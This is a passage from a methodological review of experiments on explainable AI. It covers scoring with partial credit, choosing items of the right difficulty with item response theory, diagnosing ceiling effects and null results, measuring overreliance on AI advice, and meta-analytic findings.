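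Koujalgi and colleagues distinguish floors caused by the scoring from floors and ceilings that occur because people give the same answer. Partial credit can remove only the first kind, because if most people in every group choose the same square, they get the same score under any of these measures.

Only the first prediction had scores spread widely enough for a useful comparison, and it produced the only significant result. Average loss in rank differed between the eight groups (F(7, 78) = 2.21, p = .042). The difference came from the 13 people who saw both the board chart and the best-to-worst chart, and it disappeared when the researchers removed them (p = .68). Their average loss was 15.4 ranks, little better than the 16.5 expected from choosing randomly among the 34 free squares. The average was 10.6 in the group without explanations and between 5.1 and 9.6 in the other six groups.

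So partial credit did not show that explanations helped, and it gave only weak evidence that they hurt. If explanations had no effect and the researchers tested each of the four predictions separately at the 5% level, they would have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Trying several measures on each prediction raises that chance further. A p-value of .042 would not be significant after a standard correction for even two tests. Koujalgi and colleagues present the result as a real difference that right-or-wrong scoring had missed, but they also say it is unclear whether their techniques are good enough, since they had gone only from no significant results to one. Because that result comes from a single position on the board, it may reflect that position more than the charts.

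Partial credit can also give a few careless answers more influence. On the fourth prediction, the group that saw only the best-to-worst chart missed by an average of 2.8 ranks, while two other groups averaged zero. Each group had about ten people, so one person who picked a square near the bottom of the agent's ranking could have caused the whole difference.

### The same measures with four options

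Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed the Four Towers data from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). In Four Towers, an agent controls a tank and must attack one of four quadrants of a map at each decision. Anderson and colleagues built the game themselves because commercial strategy games have so many possible actions that participants notice different decisions.

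The 124 participants predicted 14 attacks. One group saw no explanations. A second saw reward bars, which show how many points the agent expects from each kind of outcome. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the features of the map that most affected the agent's estimates. The fourth saw both. Explanations appeared only after each prediction, so people had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions.

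Scores hit floors and ceilings even with only four options. At least 75% of the control group was right on four of the decisions. On two others, no group scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and on one of these, nobody who saw only reward bars was right. The agent had attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, which ran against people's intuitions, and a shared wrong expectation like this can push scores below chance.

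The explanations helped on some decisions and hurt on others. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) report in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same experiment, that people who saw reward bars predicted better on all three maps with an enemy tank. Some of them had learned that the agent cared more about destroying enemy bases than tanks. On three other decisions, the control group was the most accurate and people who saw both explanations were the least accurate, apparently because the combination overwhelmed them. Anderson and colleagues warn that pooling such different situations cancels out the effects.

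The reanalysis still added up each person's losses over the 14 decisions, and found no significant difference between groups in either rank (p = .59) or value (p = .87). Modified rank-biased overlap produced many ties, with the group that saw both explanations best or joint best on ten decisions and the control group on eight. With only four options, partial credit can distinguish only a few degrees of error. Summing value losses also gives far more weight to some decisions than to others. Naming the agent's third choice at the first decision adds 315 points to a person's loss, while the largest total loss for anyone over all 14 decisions was about 1,250.

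People did learn something from the explanations, though. Those who saw both kinds described the agent's decision-making significantly better than the control group did (p = .005), even though their predictions were no better overall.

### What the measures require

Scoring predictions by loss in value or by rank requires an agent that assigns values to its options. If the agent outputs only its chosen action, researchers can only score predictions as right or wrong. Calculating loss in value takes two values, one for the agent's choice and one for the person's prediction. A full ranking requires a value for every option, which may take too much computing when there are very many options.

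The boundaries between grades are arbitrary. The agent's fourth-best square earns an A and its fifth-best a B, even if the agent values them almost equally, while an F covers more than half the board. Different boundaries could have spread out the grades for the second and third predictions, which were at the ceiling. Researchers should choose the boundaries before they see the data, because trying several sets and reporting the one that separates the groups would increase the risk of a false positive.

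Partial credit may also reward skill at the game. A good player tends to name strong moves, which a competent agent also values highly, and so loses few points even without understanding how the agent works. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a task where people predict the number of bicycle rentals. Its score is the average distance between people's predictions and the true numbers, so it measures how wrong they are without needing the AI to rank answers. But people can also predict well from their own intuition about bicycle rentals, so the researchers added separate measures of whether people understood the model and could identify its errors.

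Researchers can also reduce the number of answers. Anderson and colleagues cite a StarCraft II experiment whose multiple-choice question listed only some of the possible actions. This raises the chance level, and the difficulty then depends on which wrong answers the researchers include. Koujalgi and colleagues suggest treating similar actions as one. In basketball, for example, researchers could combine all jump shots because they look alike, or all two-point attempts because they produce the same result. Either grouping requires knowledge of the game, which partial credit was meant to make unnecessary. None of these changes would make an obvious winning move harder to predict, so researchers still need to select suitable items before the study.

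### Later use of loss in value

*Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, applied the measure to 17 predictions by 69 people in a board game of the same kind. Everyone saw explanations of the agent's moves, 34 people in an original design and 35 in a revised one. The two groups differed visibly on only one prediction when answers were scored as right or wrong, but on six when they were scored by loss in value.

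Participants' comments suggested a reason. The revised design listed the agent's top five options for its previous move. On three of the six predictions, the game was still heading in the same direction, so the old list still predicted the next move well. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who saw the list chose outdated squares from it significantly more often than people who did not see it. Scoring by loss in value showed both a benefit and a harm that right-or-wrong scoring had mostly hidden.

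This is more encouraging than the original results, but the researchers identified the six differences from their charts and report no individual significance tests. With 17 predictions, some visible differences are likely by chance. The paper also shares three authors with the one that proposed the measure, so it is not an independent test.

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the same experiment. The revised design improved people's descriptions of how the agent worked (one-tailed p = .049) but appears to have made their predictions worse. The scoring guide also accepts the observation that the agent sometimes failed to pick a high-scoring square. This creates a problem for loss in value, which becomes negative when a person names a square that the agent valued more highly than its own choice. The workshop paper avoids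 negative scores by ignoring the sign. As a result, someone who correctly works out which square the agent values most is marked down when the agent takes a worse one, while someone who names another mediocre square may be marked down very little.

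## Choosing test problems of the right difficulty

No scoring method can compare two groups on an item that nearly everyone answers the same way, so researchers have to deal with difficulty before the main study. They can do this in five steps:

1. Give a pool of candidate items to people like the intended participants, without explanations.
2. Estimate people's accuracy on each item.
3. Keep items spread around the accuracy at which an answer is most informative.
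4. Make the items equally difficult across phases and conditions.
5. Fix the set of items, and any rules for excluding participants, before the main study.

Teams should choose items based only on how well people do on them without explanations. If a team also piloted the explanations and kept the items where the explanations helped most, it would partly be selecting chance results.

When an AI gives advice, the pilot needs one group working alone and another that sees only the AI's suggestions. In a visual puzzle experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 20 people working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Four other groups of 20 saw suggestions from an AI that was right 60% of the time, with or without further information, and solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. People could rarely solve these puzzles on their own, but a pilot in which everyone saw suggestions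 would have made them look moderately difficult. People also had trouble correcting the AI. When it was wrong, they found the right answer between 16.2% and 37.5% of the time, depending on the group.

### The most informative accuracy

Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exams, relates the chance of a correct answer to a person's ability and the properties of the item. Its three-parameter model is:

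P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability and b is difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the probability of success rises with ability, and c is the accuracy of people with almost no ability, which is often close to chance. With a = 1 and c = 0, this is the log-odds model from the earlier worked example. In that model an explanation adds a benefit d to ability, so items that measure ability precisely also measure the benefit precisely.

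The precision that one answer contributes is called its information. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, gives the formula:

I = a² × ((1 − P)/P) × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To find the accuracy at which information peaks, take the logarithm of I and set its derivative with respect to P to zero:

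2/(P − c) = 1/P + 1/(1 − P)

This simplifies to 2P² − P − c = 0, and the solution is:

P = (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4

Without guessing, c is 0 and P is 0.5. With four options, c is 0.25 and P is (1 + √3)/4, or 0.683. With two options, c is 0.5 and P is (1 + √5)/4, or 0.809.

| Answer format | Most informative accuracy | Information at that point (a = 1) | Accuracies that give over 70% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
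| No guessing | 50% | 0.250 | 23% to 77% |
| Four options | 68% | 0.155 | 50% to 85% |
| Two options | 81% | 0.090 | 69% to 91% |

The peak is fairly flat, so an item ten points away from it is still useful. The number of options matters more. Even at the best difficulty, a two-option item provides only 36% as much information as an item that nobody can guess, so a test needs almost three times as many items. Two options also make overreliance harder to measure, because a person guessing at random would accept half of the AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits partly for this reason.

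*Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)*, a textbook chapter, quotes slightly higher targets that Lord published in 1952, of 74% for items with four options and 85% for items with two. By the formula above, items at those levels still provide about 96% of the maximum information, so the choice of target makes little difference.

The targets are approximate because c is not simply the chance of guessing correctly. People may rule out an implausible option, which raises their accuracy, or choose a wrong one that looks right, which lowers it. In *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, Han (2012) warns against reading c as a guessing rate and found that the other two parameters do not accurately reflect discrimination and difficulty either.

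The control group's accuracy should be slightly below the target, since a useful explanation will move the other group above it. With four options and a benefit of 0.8 log-odds, the best control accuracy is about 61%. The explanation then raises accuracy to about 75%, and the earlier sample-size formula gives 159 people per group for one answer each. A control accuracy of 68% requires about 167 per group. On the easy maze from the worked example, if people who cannot work out the answer guess among the four exits, the explanation raises accuracy only from 96.3% to 98.3%, and the experiment requires about 1,025 people per group.

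### What a small pilot can measure

Vasconcelos and colleagues screened their mazes with six online workers, who attempted them without AI. They kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and dropped a medium or hard maze if all six did. But six workers are too few to judge the difficulty of a single maze well. If 90% of people can solve it, the chance that all six workers will is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

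| True accuracy on the maze | Chance of keeping it as easy | Chance of keeping it as medium or hard |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 6% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 80% | 26% | 74% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% |

A maze with a true accuracy of 90% could therefore pass either test about equally often. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 54%, at 95% confidence. The rule for medium and hard mazes also set no minimum accuracy, so it would almost always keep a maze on which everyone was guessing. The screening still moved each group's average in the intended direction, and maze size probably accounted for most of the difference in difficulty.

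For an item with a true accuracy of 68%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 20 people and 9 points with 100. The average over a whole set of items is more precise, so a modest pilot may be enough to set the overall difficulty even if it can't rank individual items. Teams with a large pool of items can give each pilot participant only some of them.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) used pilots of 19 and 20 people to sort images into easy and difficult ones for a task in which people checked an AI's work. In one pilot, accuracy on correct images was 98% for easy ones and 71% for difficult ones. On partially wrong images, accuracy was 83% for easy ones and 41% for difficult ones. Because "difficult" covered both images that most people judged correctly and images that most people got wrong, readers need the measured accuracies as well as the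 labels. The researchers later moved a box in four images and retested their difficulty, which was sensible because a small change can make an item much easier or harder.

Items chosen for their extreme pilot scores will usually have less extreme scores in the main study, because some of the pilot scores were due to luck. If all six pilot workers solved a maze, workers' true accuracy on it is probably still below 100%. Researchers should therefore use the pilot to select items but report difficulty from the main study's control group.

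Pilots can also reveal problems that accuracy does not. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes six pilots. Participants in the first three found a scheduling task more like organising than problem-solving and preferred to do it by hand. The researchers replaced it with a more complex task for the other three pilots, which they also used to set time limits.

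### Matching phases and conditions

An experiment that measures improvement needs equally difficult items before and after the explanations. The compound failures shown by Das and Chernova may not have met this requirement. In the second experiment by Das and colleagues, all participants diagnosed failures in a kitchen first and then in an office. The control group made the same switch, so the comparison between groups was fair, but a difference in difficulty between the rooms could still have moved everyone's scores closer to the ceiling or floor.

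Randomly assigning items to phases for each participant prevents consistent differences in difficulty between phases. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) combined this with a shared set of items. Participants estimated the probability that the white blood cell in each image was a blast cell, one of the two types in the study. Of the 100 trials, 20 used a common set of images that the researchers repeated in every phase, with equal numbers of both types and a balance of difficulty. The researchers drew the other 80 separately for each participant, without replacement, in proportion to the mix of difficulty in the whole collection. The common images allow a direct comparison between phases, although people may remember them. The other images reduce that risk but leave some chance variation in difficulty.

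Conditions can differ in difficulty even if the AI's accuracy is the same in each. In the visual puzzle experiment, the suggestions with written explanations came from one model and those with heatmaps came from another. The researchers selected items so that each condition had six correct suggestions and four wrong ones. But two models may fail on different puzzles, and one model's mistakes may be easier to spot. The cleanest comparison uses the same items and suggestions in every condition and changes only the explanation.

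### Excluding people with perfect scores

Some researchers deal with a ceiling by removing participants instead of items. Das and colleagues recruited 80 people and excluded the ten who had perfect scores before seeing any explanations, assuming they were not novices. In their second experiment, the same criteria left 41 of 45 people. Das and Chernova excluded three of 93.

The exclusions remove people whose scores could not improve. Their scores would stay the same or fall in every group, making a benefit harder to detect. But some of the remaining participants are still near the ceiling. Someone who got five of the six initial failures right can gain at most 17 percentage points in accuracy.

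A perfect score on six items is also weak evidence of expertise. A person who solves 80% of such items has a 26% chance of getting all six right. Das and Chernova's study had 16 initial items, and the same person would have only a 3% chance of getting all of those right, so the longer test identifies experts more reliably.

Excluding participants also changes whom the results describe. If an explanation adds ten points for the 70 people who remain and nothing for the ten who were removed, the average benefit for all 80 is 8.75 points. A household robot would have to explain itself to both kinds of people.

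Another problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for unusually low or high scores to score closer to their usual level next time. Suppose everyone has an 80% chance of solving each failure on a six-item test. About 26% will get a perfect score by luck. If the researchers exclude them, the others will average 72.9% on the first test and about 80% on the next, so they will appear to improve by seven points even if they see no AI explanations.

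The control groups in the robot studies protect against both this error and the effect of practice. Excluding people based on scores from after the explanations began would be worse, because a good explanation would cause more people to be removed from the group that received it.

It's better to include harder items in the initial test, so that few people get everything right. If a study needs novices, researchers can select them with a separate screening test and then measure their starting level with new items, which largely removes regression to the mean. They can also keep everyone, adjust for initial scores in the analysis, and report results with and without the people who got the maximum initial score.

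### How often the AI should be wrong

Experiments on overreliance also need enough wrong suggestions. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a 20-item test contains one error on average, and a participant who sees only one error can only have an overreliance rate of 0% or 100%. If errors occur at random for each participant, about 36% of participants will see none. If everyone sees the same error, the result may depend on some peculiarity of that item.

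Suppose an explanation reduces overreliance from 50% to 31%, again a benefit of 0.8 log-odds. Detecting this requires about 101 wrong suggestions per group if the answers are independent. If each person sees only one wrong suggestion, each group needs about 101 people. If each person sees 20 items and the AI is right on 80% of them, four suggestions are wrong, so about 26 people per group would be enough. In practice, the number is somewhat higher because one person's four answers are related.

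In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) give another reason not to use a highly accurate AI. They reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI would have done better alone. In one experiment, people detecting fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

In such a task, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people more compliant. Suppose people choose between two answers and accept 70% of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. If the AI is right 87% of the time, they score 64.8%. If an explanation leads them to accept 90% of suggestions, again whether right or wrong, their score rises to 79.6%, even though they are no better at recognising mistakes.

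Bansal and colleagues measured how well people did alone, then selected items on which the AI had similar accuracy. Across three tasks and 1,626 users, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations tended to increase accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong. With a much more accurate AI, the same tendency could have looked like a benefit.

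A task can be unsuitable even when people and the AI are similarly accurate at it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that one of these tasks, judging the sentiment of reviews, may have been too easy for explanations to help. Similar accuracy is also not always necessary. Bansal and colleagues point out that a weaker partner can still be valuable if its errors are independent of the stronger one's, though this benefit is harder to observe.

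Researchers also have to decide which items the AI gets wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated their AI and spread its errors about equally over mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that participants would not notice a pattern. Researchers who use a real model's mistakes have less control over where the errors fall. If the model fails mostly on hard items, including more of the items it gets wrong will make the test harder for people too.

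Adding AI errors makes the experiment less realistic. According to the maze study's cost-benefit account, careful work can add at most 20% of the value of a correct answer when the AI is right 80% of the time, but only 5% when it is right 95% of the time. People may therefore check suggestions in the experiment that they would accept in everyday use. Giving the errors less weight in the analysis cannot correct for this, because the extra errors may have changed how people treated every suggestion.

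Telling participants how accurate the AI is would not solve the problem either, because no single figure would be right for both the test and everyday use. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld the accuracy because such information affects trust. A team that wants to predict behaviour in everyday use could run a second, larger experiment with a realistic error rate. If the explanation reduces overreliance at both error rates, the artificial rate probably did not create the effect.

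Using mazes involves a similar compromise, since they let Vasconcelos and colleagues control difficulty precisely, but the results may not apply to messier decisions. The researchers acknowledge that people seldom solve mazes with an AI outside the laboratory, and they compare the task to chess, where a program can suggest a move and justify it by showing how the game might continue.

### Adapting difficulty to each participant

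A fixed set of problems can be too easy for some participants and too hard for others. Adaptive tests avoid this by estimating a person's ability after each answer and choosing the most informative next item. In *Optimal Item Discrimination and Maximum Information for Logistic IRT Models*, Veerkamp and Berger propose an algorithm for this choice and show that the item with the highest discrimination is not always the most informative. If a person's ability is two units above an item's difficulty and guessing is impossible, an item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.105 units of information, but an item with a discrimination of 3 provides only 0.022 because the person is almost certain to get it right.

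Adapting item difficulty to each person can hide the benefit of an explanation if researchers compare only accuracy. A person who does better because of the explanation gets harder items until their accuracy falls back to the target. The groups with and without explanations may then both score 68%, and the benefit appears only in the difficulty of the items they can solve. Researchers could compare that difficulty instead, or they could adapt the items while everyone works without explanations and then keep each person's difficulty level fixed for the rest of the experiment.

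Either method requires a large pool of items of known difficulty, so adaptation requires more piloting. A fixed set may be adequate if participants have similar abilities. For example, if an average person solves 68% of four-option items, someone one log-odds unit less able solves about 50%, and someone one unit more able solves about 84%. All three scores are within the informative range.

### Whether hard items manufacture a benefit

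Selecting harder problems can make the average benefit of an explanation look larger than it would be in use, where many problems may be easy. Choosing problems by unaided accuracy cannot, however, create a benefit for an explanation that has no effect on any of them. Replacing a task because people would rather do it by hand, as in *Confidence Without Competence*, can also exaggerate the benefit, since people may meet such tasks in their work too.

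Researchers can answer the objection by reporting the benefit at each level of difficulty and then weighting the results by how common each level is in use:

Expected gain in use = sum of (share of cases at each level × gain at that level)

In the earlier worked example, explanations added 2.7 points on easy items, 19.0 on medium items and 5.5 on hard ones. Suppose 80% of real cases are easy, 15% are medium and 5% are hard. The expected gain is then 0.80 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 19.0 + 0.05 × 5.5, or about 5.3 points. An experiment with only medium items would have shown a gain of 19.0 points, more than three times as large.

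This calculation requires data on easy items, even though a benefit is hard to detect on them. With 101 people per group at each level, the 95% interval for the expected gain runs from about 0.7 to 9.9 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the easy items, because they make up 80% of the cases. A team that mainly wants to know whether an explanation can help should assign most of its participants to medium items, while a team that wants to predict how much the explanation will help in practice needs more participants on the common cases.

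The weights also need evidence, which researchers can get by drawing a random sample of real cases and measuring how well people handle them unaided. A research collection may have a different mix of difficulty from real cases, so researchers who have only such a collection should show how the expected gain changes under several plausible mixes.

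## Telling a ceiling from an explanation that does not help

An experiment may find no benefit from explanations because the items were too easy or too hard, because people did not read the explanations, or because the explanations contained nothing useful. The explanations may also have helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Any of these causes can produce equal average scores with and without explanations, so researchers need other results to tell them apart.

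### The pattern each cause predicts

| Cause of the null result | Control group's accuracy | Results by difficulty | Time spent | Results by AI correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No headroom | Near the best possible | Benefit appears on harder items | Short in both groups | Few errors in either group, even when the AI is wrong |
| Task too hard | Near chance, or near the AI's accuracy if people copy it | Benefit appears on easier items | Long, or short if people give up | If people copy, high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong, in both groups |
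| Explanations unread | Any | No benefit at any level | Little longer than without explanations | No difference between groups |
| Explanations uninformative | Any | No benefit at any level | Longer than without explanations | No difference between groups |
| Gains and losses cancel | Usually between the extremes | Depends on where the AI errs | No clear prediction | Explanation group better when the AI is right, worse when it is wrong |

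Control accuracy is the quickest check for a ceiling. If people without explanations score 65%, a ceiling cannot explain a null result for the test as a whole, although it may affect some items. A null result can also have more than one cause. People have little reason to study an explanation when they already know the answer, so little room for improvement and short reading times often occur together.

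An experiment may also be too small to detect a real benefit. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of explanation on three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed online payments that a retailer's fraud model was unsure about. Half were fraudulent, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. The analysts' accuracy was 62.0% with only the payment data and 51.0% when they also saw the model's risk score. When explanations were added, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, which was not significantly better than with the score alone.

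A ceiling cannot explain this result, because accuracy with the score alone was close to chance. The task was not impossible for the analysts either, since they had done better without the score. Jesus and colleagues planned the experiment to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so it could easily have missed gains of six to nine points.

### Unread and uninformative explanations

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* analyzed predictions by 283 people about whether university students would graduate or drop out. They were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion, so they had room to improve. Yet in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and 87% of those who saw the hidden attention test failed it.

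The researchers first suspected carelessness, but people who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. People probably answered easy cases quickly and hesitated over hard ones. A short reading time therefore does not prove that someone ignored the task or learned nothing from the explanation. Written explanations roughly quadrupled the time people took over their final choice, but this does not prove that people read them carefully, because text takes longer to read than highlighted data.

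Researchers can test whether an explanation's content matters by adding a group that sees an explanation without useful content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* did this with chess puzzles. During practice, one group read placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added no information to the program's recommendation. Another group read actionable explanations that named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and rook at once.

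Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, and the researchers scored them on speed and the number of moves they tried. The average score was .129 after actionable explanations, .102 after placebic ones and .110 after none. Only the difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant (p = .024), so the experiment did not establish that actionable explanations were better than none. But a ceiling cannot explain why placebic explanations showed no benefit, because the group given actionable explanations scored higher on the same puzzles. Other experiments can include the same check by adding a second explanation that researchers expect to work.

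Explanations can also fail because they are too complex. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) list complexity, misleading content and cognitive overload among the reasons earlier research has given for why explanations fail. An overloaded reader may spend a long time on an explanation and gain nothing, which looks the same in a table of results as an explanation without useful content. Researchers can distinguish overload from a lack of useful content by asking people questions about the explanation's content.

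### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose an AI is right on 75% of items. Without explanations, people answer 80% of items correctly when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow the AI might change these figures to 84% and 48%. Overall accuracy is 75% in both cases, but people with the explanation do 12 points worse when the AI is wrong.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* found a similar pattern with two kinds of explanation. Sixty-five people judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. The AI recommended an answer and supported it with either photographs of similar plates or a list of ingredients. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. When the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with ingredients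 (p = .01). When the AI was right, people were right 78% of the time with photographs and 81% with ingredients. If a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, as in the prediction version of the experiment, the 15-point advantage for photographs on wrong recommendations and the 3-point disadvantage on correct ones would average out to an advantage of about 1.5 points overall.

Researchers can learn more by recording people's answers before and after the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

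| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Overreliance here means something narrower than the share of all wrong advice that people accept, because when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI.

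Easy items give few chances to observe some of these outcomes. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of people's own. If people are right 65% of the time alone, they can correct a mistake by following the AI on 28% of items. If they are right 95% of the time, they can do so on only 4%, or about one item in a 30-item test. Such a test can still show whether an explanation leads people to abandon correct answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the explanation helps them accept good advice.

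In the student task, people who had first answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer 48% of the time, and people who had first answered correctly switched to its wrong answer 34% of the time. Among people without AI experience who read written explanations, the rates were 76.7% and 73.3%. The researchers did not test these subgroup figures for significance, but they suggest that the explanations persuaded this group almost regardless of whether the AI was right.

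### Time, effort and confidence

When accuracy is near its limit, other measures may still have room to change, such as the time or effort people need.

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people tried to cook perfect soft-boiled eggs by adjusting a simulated machine, with up to five attempts at each egg. They cooked three eggs with only the AI's recommended settings, then three with an explanation of which settings to change and within what range. The success rate rose from 29% to 54%, and the average number of attempts needed fell from 2.39 to about 1.6. If the task were easier, everyone might eventually succeed with or without explanations, but the number of attempts could still show a benefit from them.

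The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six scales. Average mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 out of 100, and effort fell from 64.3 to 57.7. Both changes were significant, but the change in the overall index was not. People's ratings of their own performance, another of the six scales, rose by 17 points. If the researchers averaged the scores without reversing this scale, the rise would have offset most of the combined 20.5-point fall in mental demand, effort and frustration. The separate scales are therefore more informative than the total.

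The eggs without explanations always came first, and every group had explanations in the second half. Practice may therefore account for some of the improvement in both success and workload. People may also have found the task less demanding because they succeeded more often. If success had been equally high in both conditions, a lower workload would have been easier to attribute to the explanations.

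Chakraborty and colleagues did not record how long people took. The fraud experiment measured decision time, which fell from an average of 59.5 seconds with only the payment data to 44.6 seconds with the risk score. Accuracy also fell by 11 points, so a researcher who looked only at time would have mistaken a harmful change for a helpful one. Some of the time saved may have come from practice, since the analysts worked through the conditions in a fixed order. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change decision time.

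Near a ceiling, a difference in response time between groups is easier to interpret because both groups are about equally accurate. But people who hurry may make extra mistakes only on items harder than those in the test. Response time also has a floor, because people need time to read the item and click an answer.

Confidence is harder to use. When people predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their confidence but barely improved their accuracy. A rise in confidence is useful if it is larger for right answers than for wrong ones. A test near the ceiling produces few wrong answers, so researchers have little data for this comparison.

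### Why ratings and prediction tests cannot replace performance

A team whose decision task is too easy might switch to a prediction task or ask people which explanation they prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* shows why neither is a safe substitute. In its prediction task, 183 people used the explanations to predict which of two answers the AI would choose about each plate. They were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. That is well below the ceiling, so a ceiling effect does not explain the equal scores. The prediction task did not show the difference that appeared when people made their own decisions and the AI was wrong.

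People's preferences also depended on the task. After the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed photographs. After the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though people caught fewer of its mistakes. The researchers suggest that predicting an AI's output forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it.

The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them consider the explanations more carefully, so researchers who use this method to check whether people read explanations may change how much those people read.

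The chess players' ratings did not distinguish useful explanations from placebic ones either. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested 136 people who answered questions about a text with help from an AI. Performance did not differ significantly between the explanation conditions, but people who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations generally did worse. The AI was wrong half the time, so being sceptical of it helped. With a more accurate AI, the relationship might be weaker or even reversed.

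### What statistical analysis can recover

Statistical models can make better use of people's answers, but they cannot recover information that those answers don't contain. For right-or-wrong answers, researchers often use mixed-effects logistic regression, which fits the earlier log-odds model to the data. It estimates the benefit of the explanation while allowing for differences between people and between items. Researchers can add terms that test whether the benefit depends on difficulty or on whether the AI is right.

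*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* applied such a model to cases where the AI disagreed with people's first choice. For people without AI experience, written explanations multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 (95% interval 2.0 to 21.7). For people with experience, the model's estimates imply a factor of about 1.8. Multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise a 36% chance of switching to about 79%, roughly doubling the chance rather than multiplying it by 6.5.

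An analysis that ignores differences between people can make a result look more certain than it is. In the decision task about food, people scored 74% with explanations and 68% with only the AI's recommendations (p = .02). But the reported test treated 24 answers from each of 84 people as 2,016 independent observations. Only 19 of those people were in the group without explanations. If people's true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the p-value would be about .1.

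A logistic model still estimates the effect of explanations imprecisely when there are few errors. Suppose two groups give 1,000 answers each, with ten errors in the control group and five in the explanation group. The estimated odds of a correct answer are twice as high with explanations, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.7 to 5.9. The interval is wide despite the 2,000 answers because its width depends almost entirely on the 15 errors.

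Researchers can also check whether a result depends on the type of statistical model. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) analysed a medical experiment with ordinary linear regression and with quasi-binomial regression, which is designed for scores between 0 and 1. Explanations had a significant effect in every version of the analysis. This makes it less likely that the bounded scale created the result, although both methods use the same data.

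A Tobit model, or censored regression, treats each observed score y as a capped version of an unobserved score y*:

y = min(y*, c)

The model uses the exact score of anyone below the cap c, but for anyone at the cap it uses only the fact that the uncapped score y* is at least c. It estimates the uncapped averages from the share of people at the cap and the spread of the scores below it.

Suppose the uncapped scores have a standard deviation of 15, the cap is 100, and the uncapped averages are 105 without explanations and 113 with them. About 63% of the control group and 81% of the explanation group would score 100, which leaves enough lower scores for a Tobit model to estimate the eight-point difference. If the averages were 130 and 138 and each group had 50 people, about one person in the control group and probably nobody in the explanation group would score below 100, so the model could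 no longer estimate the difference. The model also assumes that the uncapped scores follow a normal distribution, which researchers cannot check above the cap.

Two groups pass an equivalence test if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within a chosen margin, such as five percentage points either way. A ceiling makes this test too easy to pass. With 400 people per group on the easy item from the earlier power example, the expected gain of 2.7 points has a 90% interval of about 0.5 to 4.9 points. The test would therefore show no meaningful effect, even though the same explanation adds 19 points on the medium item.

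Setting the margin in log-odds avoids this mistake. The 90% interval for the same data runs from about 0.14 to 1.46 log-odds, which extends beyond a margin of 0.5, so researchers could not claim equivalence.

### What the meta-analyses show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that averages the effects found in experiments from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

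Schemmer and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2022 with only nine articles. They also found that AI advice with explanations helped people, but Pafla and colleagues note that the explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the advice.

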